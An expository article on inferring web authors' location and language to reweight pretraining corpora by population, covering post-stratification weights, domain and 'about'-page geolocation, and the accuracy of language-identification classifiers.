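# Inferring Author Demographics to Reweight Web-Scale Text Corpora

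## Why a web corpus would be reweighted by author, and what a web page records

Demographic reweighting is a proposed way to adjust a language model's training text so that each group's share of the text matches its share of some population. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. A group's share of that corpus depends on how much the group publishes, regardless of how many people belong to it. Web pages seldom state who wrote them, so before reweighting, a developer would have to infer where the author lives, which language or dialect the author writes, and perhaps the author's age, gender or ethnicity.

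### From web crawl to training text

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name collects about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Corpus builders combine many crawls and then discard some of the text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues reduced 96 crawls to 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

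The *FineWeb Datasheet* sets out a fairly standard order for the cutting. The builders block the addresses of unwanted sites, extract the main text from each page's code, and keep the pages that a classifier labels as English. They then drop repetitive or low-quality pages, remove near-duplicates, and mask email and IP addresses. Much of the raw material is duplicated. *CuraWeb* (2026) began with 184.9 billion documents crawled over twelve years, and removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion.

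Quality filters have since grown more elaborate. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, scores every web document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, depth, safety and a few other criteria, none of which concerns who wrote it.

Training then adjusts the model to lower its average prediction error over all the tokens. If we sort the tokens by the group their authors belong to, that average splits into parts:

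L = Q_1 × L_1 + Q_2 × L_2 + …

Here L_g is the average error on text by group g, and Q_g is that group's share of the tokens. The formula does not include the number of people in the group, so a company with a million product pages influences the model as much as a million people who each publish one page of the same length. A group's share of the text can differ widely from its share of the population. Dunn and Adams (2020) found in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* that South Asia, with 23.3% of the world's people, supplied 2.7% of the words in their web corpus.

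### Whether volume decides whose views count

This matters mainly because a model learns facts as well as grammar from its text, and facts that hold for the people who write most can become its defaults. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "September" when asked when the school year starts, which is right in the United States and wrong in Australia, India and Japan.

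For opinions, the most direct measurement comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and classified each document's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, asking each one 2,160 times in varied wordings. Across the eight issues, the stances in the data correlated with those of the models at r = 0.88.

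That correlation is strong, but it rests on few data points and does not establish cause. The corpora also had very similar stances, so the study could not show that a differently balanced corpus would have produced a different model. Experiments that change the text give stronger evidence of cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Tice and colleagues, who added documents describing AI systems as aligned or misaligned to a model's pretraining. The resulting models behaved as the documents described on a variety of measures, and the effect persisted through later training.

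Neither result concerns groups of authors. Even if the text shapes a model's values, reweighting by author would correct them only if people in different groups write different things, and do so often enough to affect the model. Ceron and colleagues classified only about 5.4% of pretraining documents as leaning left or right, so doubling a group's weight would mostly double the weight of pages that take no political side. The argument for reweighting is plausible, but the size of the benefit would be uncertain even if we knew who wrote every page.

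### The population weight

The correction itself is a single division. Let P_g be the share of group g in the target population, the set of people whom the corpus is meant to match. The population weight of the group is

w_g = P_g / Q_g

A weight above 1 means the group's share of the text is smaller than its share of people, and a weight below 1 means it is larger. Multiplying each group's part of the training error by its weight turns Q_g × L_g into P_g × L_g, so the group counts in proportion to its share of people.

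Suppose a corpus has 900 pages of equal length. Group A wrote 600 of them and group B wrote 300, while each group makes up half of the population. Then:

- Q_A = 2/3 and Q_B = 1/3, while P_A = P_B = 1/2.
- w_A = (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75.
- w_B = (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5.

The 600 pages by A now count as 600 × 0.75 = 450, and the 300 pages by B count as 300 × 1.5 = 450. The total is still 900. When pages differ in length, Q_g has to be a share of tokens, because the training error is an average over tokens. A group that writes many short pages has a smaller Q_g than its share of pages.

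The formula comes from survey research, where statisticians call it post-stratification. A pollster asks respondents for their age, sex and region, sorts them into cells, and divides each cell's share of the population, taken from official figures, by its share of the sample. If women over 65 in the north are 4% of adults but only 2% of respondents, each of those respondents counts twice. The pollster can use any number of traits, provided there are figures for them in both the population and the sample.

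Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied it to machine learning, but for the people who label training data rather than those who write it. They simulated two kinds of annotator, one more likely than the other to find a tweet offensive, and trained classifiers on balanced and unbalanced pools. With an unbalanced pool, the classifier's predicted probabilities diverged from the share of annotators who had found a tweet offensive. Duplicating annotations from the underrepresented group brought the probabilities back to about the level of the balanced pool. However, accuracy on the yes-or-no label barely changed in any condition, and for hate speech, which was rarer, the adjustment did not help on the full test set. Because the researchers had simulated the annotators, they also knew every annotator's group, information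 that no web corpus provides about its authors.

### What a crawled page records

Merity (2014), in *Navigating the WARC file format*, shows a sample record from Common Crawl. It contains the page's address, the date and time of the crawl, the server's IP address, checksums and lengths, the server's reply headers, and the page's code, but it has no field for an author. Common Crawl also distributes two lighter versions of each crawl, one with extracted metadata such as headers and links, and the other with only the plain text (Common Crawl, *Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024).

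A finished corpus keeps less information than the original web page. FineWeb keeps nine fields per document: the text, an identifier, the name of the crawl, the page address, the crawl date, a file path, the language, the language classifier's confidence, and the token count. The sample document in the *FineWeb Datasheet* is a note on a peanut-flavoured dessert from a British recipe site. A reader can guess from the .co.uk address and the spelling that the writer is in Britain, but the note gives no usable sign of the writer's age, sex or schooling. It names only a chef called Tony, who suggested the topping but did not write the note, so a program that searched the text for an author's name would return the wrong person.

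A web page's code can contain information that its text lacks, such as a byline, but corpus builders tend to discard it. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that none of the pipelines behind four well-known web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) extracts page metadata. CORTEX's builders had to run a second extraction tool to recover metadata such as the publication date.

The "about" page is the closest thing on the web to a survey respondent's answers. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, searched 24 crawls for English-language sites that had one and found 10.3 million. Their classifier assigned 7.7 million of these, or three-quarters, to organisations such as firms, churches and clubs, which have a location but no age or sex to compare with a census. It assigned the other 2.6 million to individuals, 77.7% of whom stated a role, such as teacher, photographer or mother. The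 researchers left out race and gender because people state them less often on such pages and guessing risks getting them wrong. So even authors who describe themselves often omit the traits that pollsters ask for first.

### Four uses for a label

A developer who has nonetheless attached a group label to every page can use the labels in four ways, which differ in how much they change.

Resampling changes the corpus before training starts. In the example of 900 pages, the developer can multiply both weights by 4/3, which gives 1 for A and 2 for B, and then include every page by B twice. Eckman and colleagues did this with their annotations. The developer can also discard text. Keeping only 300 of A's pages gives an equal split but removes a third of the corpus. *Balancing out Bias*, a paper on fairer text classifiers, uses this second method, cutting every group to the size of the smallest.

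Weighting the training loss keeps every page in the corpus exactly once. The developer multiplies the model's error on each page by the weight of the page's group, 0.75 or 1.5, before averaging the errors. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) covers both this method and down-sampling, using weights that make all combinations of group and class label count equally. Equal weighting matches population shares only where the groups are the same size in the population.

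Metadata conditioning puts a fact about the page, such as its web address or country, in front of the text during training, so the model can learn which statements go with which sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that prepending web addresses, and dropping them near the end of training, sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, found that models trained this way were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, though longer prompts closed the gap. Because conditioning does not change the proportions of the corpus, Q_g stays the same, and a user who names no country will presumably still get the answer of whoever wrote most.

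In an audit, the developer leaves the corpus unchanged and uses the labels only to count, for instance to see which groups lose the most text in filtering. Lucy and colleagues ran ten common filters over their sites and found that one language classifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. An audit doesn't need a target population, and a mislabelled page distorts a statistic without changing what any model learns.

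### What reweighting needs

Resampling to a population and weighting the loss ask for a good deal more. A survey supplies most of it by design, since the pollster chooses the questions, the respondents answer them knowingly, and a cell with too few people can be filled by further interviews. For a web corpus, the developer has to secure five things separately:

1. The population shares P_g must be known. Official statistics cover age, sex and region in most countries, but much less beyond that. When Dunn and Adams looked for figures on language use, the United Nations data had none for Brazil.
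2. Every document needs a label, or the developer needs a defensible rule for the documents that have none.
3. The error of the labels must be known, because Q_g is itself a count of labels, and mistakes in them move the weights.
4. Each group must have written enough. A group with 10% of the population and 0.1% of the text gets a weight of 100, so that each of its pages stands in for a hundred, and people who publish nothing have no text to weight.
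5. The developer must be allowed to make the inference. A respondent agrees to state her age, whereas nobody asked the author of the dessert note.

The first requirement, a set of population shares, involves choosing which population the corpus should match. It could be all living people, adults, the speakers of one language, or the people who use the model. Dunn and Adams compared the number of web words from each country with three versions of its population. The correlation was 0.39 with the plain head count, 0.49 after an adjustment for internet access, and 0.28 after an adjustment for income per head. The better fit for internet access helps to explain where web text comes from, but it is not a reason to choose internet users as the target, because the target is the population the corpus ought to represent.

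The choice of target population can determine whether a corpus needs reweighting at all. If group B in the example is half of all adults but a third of internet users, a developer who aims to match adults gives its pages a weight of 1.5, while one who aims to match internet users gives them a weight of 1, which leaves the corpus unchanged. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users of image generators make this choice, so they can ask for pictures of "a doctor" in the proportions of the United States or of the world. Users can't make this choice for a pretraining corpus, because its builder fixes one set of proportions for everyone who will later use the model. Matching the corpus to the model's current users leaves out the people who stay away because the model serves them badly.

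## Inferring where a web page comes from

Location is the easiest trait to start with, because a web page's address, server and code often contain some trace of a place. These traces can conflict. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Egyptian recipes written in Arabic, published under a .com address and delivered through a French network. The address indicates no country, the server indicates France, and a tag in the page's code indicates Egypt, but whoever wrote the recipes could live in either country or in neither.

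### Addresses, servers and page code

The simplest signal is the country-code domain, an address ending that belongs to one country, such as .ca for Canada. It shows which national registry the site's owner signed up with. Endings such as .com and .org belong to no country, so this method can't place pages that use them. Dunn and Adams also had to leave out .ai, .io, .tv and a few other country-code domains because sites use them for purposes unrelated to the country, and this removed the countries that own those endings from the corpus.

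A program can also find the country where a site's server is located by looking up the server's IP address in a database. The server's country is a poor guide to the author's when the site rents server space abroad or uses a content delivery network that keeps copies of its pages in many countries.

Many pages declare a language in their code, sometimes with a region attached, as in en-GB for British English. The site's builder or a template sets this tag, and nobody checks it. A tag that gives only a language rarely identifies the country. In *AtlasNLP* (2026), a study of which countries language datasets represent, annotators did not accept English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili as sufficient evidence of a country.

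Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to infer the region of every document in the pretraining corpus FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, 30.9 billion documents in total, from web addresses alone. They first built a table of 1.3 million address patterns from a sample of Common Crawl records, assigning each pattern the region that its pages' declared and detected languages best supported. For every document, their program then checked the address for an explicit region setting, then a match in the table, then hints such as a country name, and finally a country-code domain. It found a region for 25.61% of the documents.

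The researchers compared samples of these labels with the server's country and the region that the page declared. Among the labels they trusted most, 21.9% matched the server and 41.4% matched the declared region, counting only pages where the signal was available. The label, server and declared region all agreed for 9.1% of pages and all differed for 14.4%. Among the labels with no support from the table, all three differed for 33.2%. The table drew on declared languages, so the 41.4% probably makes the labels look more reliable than they are. These comparisons cannot show which signal is right, because nobody knows where the pages' authors were. The researchers offer the labels only as weak evidence for auditing a corpus.

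### News outlets and scientific papers

Some collections already label each document with a country of origin. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models on one of these, the NOW corpus of online news. After filtering, it held about 27 million articles, 4 million (15%) of them from Africa. That is close to Africa's share of the world's population, whereas African domains supplied only 3.7% of the words in Dunn and Adams's web corpus. A collection built from chosen outlets can therefore be much better balanced than a crawl. But the recorded country is the outlet's, so a foreign correspondent's report or a reprinted agency story gets the wrong author location, and the method covers only news.

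Where no such record exists, researchers combine several signals. *Web search in Latin America* (2026), a study of the sources that search engines and language models retrieve, used the country-code domain first. For sites without one, it used the country in the WHOIS register, which lists who registered a domain, and failing that, the country that sent the site the most traffic. Only 0.001% of results ended up without a country. But the label can refer to the site's registry, its owner or its readers, depending on which step supplied it. A newspaper that exiles write abroad for people at home could therefore get either country.

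A nearly complete set of labels can also be mostly wrong. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) tried to identify the country of each site's main audience. The researchers visited 48 sites whose assigned country was compatible with the domain ending and found the country correct for 14 (29%). The sample is small, but the error is too large to be due to chance.

Scientific papers are easier to place than most web pages because their authors normally state where they work. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports a country for 92% of the papers examined. The researchers looked first at the authors' email addresses, then the text above the abstract, then the rest of the paper. They still had to deal with ambiguous names such as Jordan, which can be a person or a country, and Georgia, which can be a country or an American state.

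### Comparing words with people

Dunn and Adams conducted the baseline study of how web text relates to population. They started with 81.5 billion pages that Common Crawl had collected from 2014 to 2017. After they removed duplicates, menus and other noise, and every page without a usable country-code domain, 16.65 billion words from 166 countries remained.

The correlation between a country's word count and its United Nations population estimate was 0.39, or 0.49 after adjusting for internet access. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for 15% and 24% of the variation in word counts. Most of the difference between countries therefore comes from something other than how many people live there or can get online. India's share of the words was 17.3 percentage points below its share of the world's people, and Estonia's was 2.9 points above.

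Dunn and Adams also collected 4.14 billion words from Twitter, searching within 50 km of 10,000 cities. The correlation between a country's volume of web text and its volume of tweets was only 0.05. They took this as a strong sign that the two sources represent different populations, and thought their collection methods were unlikely to have caused the gap. The second claim is harder to accept, because North America supplied 8.5% of the Twitter words and 1.4% of the web words, and at least part of that difference must come from leaving out .com. Either way, developers cannot apply weights computed for web pages to social media.

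### Regional weights and the missing .com pages

The table gives the population weights of six regions, calculated from Dunn and Adams's corpus and from a later version of it, which *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) expanded to 423 billion words. Both calculations use the same population shares.

| Region | Share of people | Share of words, 16.65bn corpus | Weight | Share of words, 423bn corpus | Weight |
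|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.6 | 3.6% | 6.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 3.9 | 1.4% | 7.3 |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 1.7 | 11.6% | 1.9 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 0.39 | 33.7% | 0.17 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 0.09 | 15.3% | 0.16 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% | 0.40 |

With the first set of weights, a word from South Asia would count about a hundred times as much as one from Eastern Europe. Both directions look plausible, and both hold in the larger corpus.

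The weight for North America is misleading. The region has 4.8% of the people and 1.4% of the words, so its text would be multiplied by 3.4, though few people would believe that the web contains too little American text. Dunn and Adams warned that their method would undercount the United States because the country makes little use of its own domain, .us. The missing pages are under .com, where the method cannot count them.

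In the larger corpus, the adjustment for North America reverses. Its builder also left out .com, but used more crawls and changed the cleaning rules, and North America's share rose to 12.2%. The region's weight fell from 3.4 to 0.40, so a developer would now cut North American text by more than half. The weight for Sub-Saharan Africa nearly doubled. The populations had not changed between the two calculations, so the weights partly depend on how the corpus was built. Dunn suggests sampling by population to get a geographically balanced subset, which is possible, but only for pages that have a location.

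The developer also has to decide what to do with the rest. Discarding every page without a location would have cost FineWeb and FineWeb-2 three-quarters of their documents. Keeping those pages at a weight of 1 can cancel the correction. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages of equal length, of which 2,500 have a location, and 35 of those (1.4%) are North American. Suppose also that 3,000 of the 7,500 pages without a location are in fact North American. Then:

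- North America's true share is 3,035 / 10,000, or about 30%, so the right weight is 4.8 / 30.35 = 0.16.
- The method instead multiplies the 35 pages it can see by 3.4, which makes about 120.
- The 3,000 pages it cannot see stay as they are, and North America ends with about 3,120 pages out of 10,000, or 31%.

The developer's reweighting has moved the region's share slightly further from its 4.8% target. The figure of 3,000 unseen pages is an assumption, but any large number gives the same result.

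### Places named on "about" pages

A page's text can supply some of the location information missing from its address. For the 10.3 million English-language sites with an "about" page, Lucy and colleagues used geoparsing, which means finding place names in a text and matching each one to a location. Their tool, Mordecai3, finds the names, looks up candidates in the GeoNames database, and uses the surrounding words to choose between them. In "I'm from Alexandria, Virginia", it should choose the American city over the Egyptian one. They then assigned each site the country that its "about" page mentioned most often.

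This gave a country for 63.2% of the sites, compared with 10.38% from country-code domains. About half of the located sites (3.3 million of 6.5 million) were in Northern America, which here means mainly the United States and Canada. The sample is limited to English, and this share is of sites rather than words, so it is not comparable with the 1.4% above, but it suggests how much a domain-based count can miss.

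To check accuracy, the researchers annotated 200 "about" pages by hand. In the main text, they describe 91.0% as the overall accuracy of the site labels. According to the appendix, it is the share of pages for which the chosen country was a correct reading of some place on the page. If the tool resolves a mention of Paris to France, the label counts as correct, even if the page's author only went there on holiday. The researchers also report that 79.46% of located sites came from, or were based in, the country they mentioned most.

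Reweighting by origin depends on the lower figure, which means that about one label in five is wrong. That figure is based on at most 200 pages, so its margin of error is at least five or six points. If it holds for the whole collection, the method finds the right country for about half of all the sites (63.2% × 79.46%). The test was also fairly generous, because either country counted as correct for an author who was born in one and now lives in another, although a census would count that person only where they live.

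Better software would fix some of these errors. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, tested newer methods on the captions of web images. In their program, a language model extracts the place names, the program retrieves matching entries from GeoNames, and the model then chooses a country. On 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the program gave were correct (precision), and it found 93% of the countries in the labels (recall). An older tool, Geoparsepy, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 67%.

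Resolving place names is therefore a nearly solved problem, at least for short English texts, but many texts don't name a place. Basu and colleagues found no usable location in 55% to 58% of the captions in three English datasets. When a caption did name a place, it was the place in the picture. A British tourist's photograph of a beach in Kenya counts as Kenyan, and a geoparser would likewise assign a blog post about the trip to Kenya.

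### What filtering does to regional shares

Location labels like these are accurate enough for an audit of filtering. Lucy and colleagues paired each "about" page with another page from the same site and ran their ten filters on the second page. Four were language classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be English. The other six measured quality, either by simple rules about length and repetition or by resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and pages linked by Reddit users.

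Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The widest reported gap was 2.4-fold, between Eastern Asia and Northern Europe under CLD2. Part of the reason is subject matter, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a single topic, equipment and production, which most filters scored poorly wherever the site was based. The rest has more to do with language. Regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs that the classifiers took for another language. Some were English text full of foreign names, and others really were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, on pages that also had English. After the researchers adjusted for topic, page length and a few other properties, all four language classifiers still scored Asia lowest of the continents. The researchers found no reliable link between a country's wealth and its scores.

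These gaps are much smaller than the ones in the table of weights. CLD2 removed only 5.2% of pages overall. The Gopher rules, a set of simple quality rules, removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, which lowers the amount of Eastern Asian text relative to Northern European text by about 7%. A developer who computes weights after filtering would correct that automatically, but the weights would not bring back the kind of page that the filter removed. If a language classifier deletes bilingual pages from Taiwan, upweighting the remaining Taiwanese pages gives more influence to authors who write only in English.

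### From a place to a person's traits

A developer might also try to estimate an author's age, income or schooling from the location. Censuses publish data on these traits for small areas, so the developer could assign a district's averages to a page known to come from there. This requires a more precise location than a country, and the tools are less accurate at that level. In the check on "about" pages, Mordecai3 linked only 62.7% of place mentions to the right GeoNames entry.

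Even when a page's location is known perfectly, inferring its author's traits from that location risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating an area's average as if it described the individuals in it. The people in a district who publish web pages may be quite unlike their neighbours. For example, two towns of equal size might have degree rates of 70% and 30% among adults, so that graduates are half of the combined population. If residents of the first town wrote 600 pages and residents of the second wrote 300, the town averages would attribute about 57% of the pages to graduates, even if graduates actually wrote 90% of the pages in both towns.

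A developer who knows only each page's town weights the pages so that each town counts for 450. Using the census averages, the developer estimates that graduates wrote 0.7 × 450 + 0.3 × 450 = 450 of the 900 pages, which matches their share of the population. The corpus therefore appears balanced by education, but graduates actually wrote 810 of the pages, or 90%, the same share as before the weighting.

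Area data can still support conclusions about areas. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They matched each school to its ZIP code, a US postal district, and its county, and added figures on house prices, education, voting and rural population. They then rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used to select web text for its model GPT-3, and used it to score every article for quality.

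School newspapers from richer, more educated and more urban places got higher scores. A newspaper's average score correlated with the share of local adults who held a degree (0.30), the median home value (0.27) and the rural share of the county (−0.30). Each effect was modest once the researchers adjusted for the others. A 17-percentage-point difference in the share of graduates was associated with a one-point difference in the average quality score, and all the traits together accounted for 14% of the variation between schools. These results show that the filter favours text from some kinds of place over others, although the schools were not a random sample and all used the same website template.

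Gururangan and colleagues use data about schools' surroundings to argue that the filter favours authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds. The students who write for a school's paper may come from better-off families than their classmates, and the researchers acknowledge that one ZIP code can contain schools with very different resources. This imprecision does little damage to their main result, which is about the filter. It would matter much more to a developer who used the same figures to weight individual articles, because the education figure counts local adults with degrees, and high school students wrote the articles.

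## Language identification and what a language label says about an author

Web addresses gave a region for only about a quarter of the documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, but every document in both corpora has a language label. Corpus builders run language identification, the automatic classification of text by language, on nearly everything they crawl. A developer could therefore treat each language as a group, look up how many people speak it, and weight the text to match. Language would then be a proxy label, an inferred property of the page used in place of an unrecorded fact about its author. This works only if the labels are correct and the developer wants to weight all speakers of a language as one group.

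### How a classifier assigns a language

The classifiers behind many recent multilingual corpora use fastText, a small program that is fast enough to run on billions of pages. Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *ConLID*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program cuts each word into short runs of characters, called n-grams. In runs of three, "water" becomes "wat", "ate" and "ter".
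2. It looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for each run and each whole word.
3. It averages these vectors into one, which discards the order of the words.
4. A final layer computes a score for each language from the average.
5. The program converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
6. It returns the language with the highest probability.

Corpus builders can discard a text if no language gets a high enough probability. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual corpus, used a cut-off of 0.5. Google's CLD3 also uses character runs, but passes them through a small neural network.

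HPLT and FineWeb-2 give each document one label, while an older corpus, OSCAR, labelled each line. A whole document offers more evidence than a line, but if its author switches between Turkish and German, a single label counts the entire page as one or the other. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) built *MixLID* to label each word. On text that mixes two languages, it labelled 93% of words correctly on average, compared with 72% for the best earlier tool they tested.

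A language identification program can only choose from the languages in its training data. There are more than 7,000 languages, and even GlotLID, the classifier that labelled FineWeb-2, covers only about 2,000. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Louisiana Creole. A few thousand people speak it, and some of them write it online, but the leading classifiers have no label for it. When the researchers entered a Louisiana Creole sentence into Google Translate, it identified the language as Bambara, which is spoken in West Africa. A developer who weights by language can't weight Louisiana Creole speakers separately.

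### Why rare languages fill up with other text

Bayes' rule shows why rare languages are difficult even when a classifier covers them. The probability that a text is in a given language depends on how well the text fits the language, multiplied by how common the language is. Dent and colleagues suppose that English makes up 40% of all text and a rare language one text in a million. They then take a sentence that is a hundred times as probable in the rare language as in English:

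- English: 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004
- Rare language: 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

English is still 4,000 times as likely as the rare language. A classifier that used the true frequencies would almost never find the rare language, so developers usually train on more balanced samples. The classifier then finds the rare language, but also mislabels text in other languages as the rare one.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give a formula for the share of a label's pages that really are in the language:

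precision = x r / (x r + (1 − x) f)

Here x is the language's true share of all pages, r is the share of its pages that the classifier finds, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of other pages that wrongly get the label. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages and 1,000 of them, one in a million, are in the rare language. With r = 99% and f = 0.01%:

- The classifier finds 990 of the 1,000 pages.
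- It also gives the label to about 100,000 other pages.
- Precision is 990 / 100,990, or about 1%.

For even half of the labelled pages to be right, f would have to fall to about one in a million. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports an average rate of about 2 in 100,000 for its new classifier, UniLID, on its largest test set. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the labelled pages would be in the language. The rate is above average for some languages, since one that resembles English gets far more false positives than one with its own script.

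These errors can hide the shortage a developer wants to correct. If one person in 10,000 speaks the language in the example, its true population weight is 100. But the label covers about 101 pages in a million, so the developer would calculate a weight of about 1 and conclude that the language is already represented in proportion to its speakers.

Caswell and colleagues used a classifier that did well on clean test data but poorly on a crawl of about 100 billion documents. When human judges checked samples from 17 languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. The share was 98.8% for Divehi, which has its own script, and zero for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which is close to Portuguese. Half of the text labeled Oromo was English sentences that repeated "essay", because the word's character sequences are common in Oromo. Most of the text labeled Varhadi was badly decoded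 PDF files.

Dropping sentences in which fewer than 20% of the words appeared on a word list for the language raised the median to 52.5%, and a larger neural classifier raised it to 71.2%. But even with the larger classifier, only 16% of the text labeled Swiss German was in Swiss German. *FineWeb2* (2025) also recommends word lists for small languages, for the same reason.

Published corpora had similar problems. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked samples of about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five web datasets. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. In mC4, one of the five datasets, 72% of the sentences were acceptable text in the right language with all languages weighted equally, and 93% were with languages weighted by size. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, so the 72%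 is not an average for the whole dataset. Still, the gap shows that overall accuracy can be high even when the labels for small languages are useless.

### Accuracy on real web pages

The best current measurement comes from *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). More than eighty annotators marked the lines in their own languages on pages from Common Crawl, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages. The researchers then tested eight classifiers on these lines and on five other test sets, including FLORES+, which consists of clean, professionally translated sentences.

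The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 when both are perfect. The averages count every language equally. "Covered" means the score includes only languages the classifier has a label for.

| Classifier | CommonLID languages covered | CommonLID, covered | CommonLID, all 109 | FLORES+, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 87.8 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
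| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 90.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 71.5 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 80.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86.2 |
| AfroLID (African languages only) | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 67.9 |

Every classifier scored 5 to 28 points lower on web pages than on clean sentences. GlotLID, the best on FLORES+, dropped from 96.5 to 68.6. CLD2, which dates from 2013, did best on the languages it covers but has no label for 41 of the 109.

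The two test sets contain different languages, which accounts for some of the drop. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier version of GlotLID only on languages that MixLID also covers, which tend to be better documented. This version scored 83.5 on CommonLID and 99.6 on FLORES+, and it labelled 94.6% of the CommonLID lines correctly. So the label on a web page is usually right for a language with plenty of text online.

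CommonLID's builders acknowledge an important limitation. They used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to find most of the pages for annotation, then included all three in the test. Text that no existing tool recognised was unlikely to be sampled, so the scores probably overstate how much of each language the classifiers find. Having speakers of rare languages read random web pages until they found their own language would have avoided this, but would have taken far too long. The benchmark also doesn't contain languages in the same proportions as the web, so a developer can't use its precision figures to estimate a classifier's precision on a crawl.

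A general language model does not clearly improve on GlotLID. On a smaller sample from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 91.8 on 76 widely covered languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. That comparison favours GlotLID, because the sample included Bible translations and GlotLID's training data for many small languages came mainly from the Bible.

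Human annotators don't always agree either. Of the 67,625 lines that more than one annotator labelled, 2,137 received conflicting labels, and more than half of those conflicts were between different labels for Arabic.

### Merged dialects and absorbed languages

Fedorova and colleagues had the same difficulty with Arabic. Version 2 of their classifier, OpenLID, confused the Arabic dialects so often that the team merged eight of them into one label for version 3. They also merged Iranian Persian with Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan.

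Merging labels makes them more accurate, but a developer can no longer weight the merged groups separately. Suppose a corpus has twenty pages in Iranian Persian for every page in Dari. Iran has roughly twice as many people as Afghanistan, so each Dari page should get much more weight than each Iranian Persian page. With a single label, all the pages get the same weight, and the ratio stays at twenty to one.

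Separate labels for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian can be unreliable. Version 2 had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet, and a manual check found that half of the "Bosnian" in HPLT 3.0 was Serbian. Version 3 added the label. Researchers tested version 3 on 2,600 sentences from parliamentary debates, each tagged with the country of the parliament. Only 12% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian came from Bosnia's parliament, and it recognised only 54% of those from Serbia's parliament as Serbian.

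The researchers then examined samples of the errors that remained when they combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID. About a fifth of the sentences had no feature distinguishing the three languages, so even a native speaker could not label them with confidence. Slightly more than a fifth were loose and colloquial, and the program often labelled these as not being language at all. Corpus builders normally discard text with that label, so this error removes the writing of people who write informally.

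For HPLT 4.0, the builders kept only text on which two language identification programs, OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, agreed. This gave the fewest false positives on general test sets, but the programs never agreed on a sample of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, so the rule would have discarded all of these users' text.

Classifiers can also assign text in one language to a closely related one, because some sentences are valid in both. "Je to obrovský problém" means "it is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak. Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected 2,899 such sentences for *CHALIS*, in four pairs of European languages, and had native speakers or advanced students confirm that each was valid in both. GlotLID labelled 97% of the Portuguese–Galician sentences as Portuguese and 2% as Galician. It labelled 81% of the Spanish–Catalan sentences as Spanish and 12% as Catalan. Classifiers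 do not always favour the larger language. OpenLID labelled 91% of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Czech, but fastText labelled more of them Slovak than Czech.

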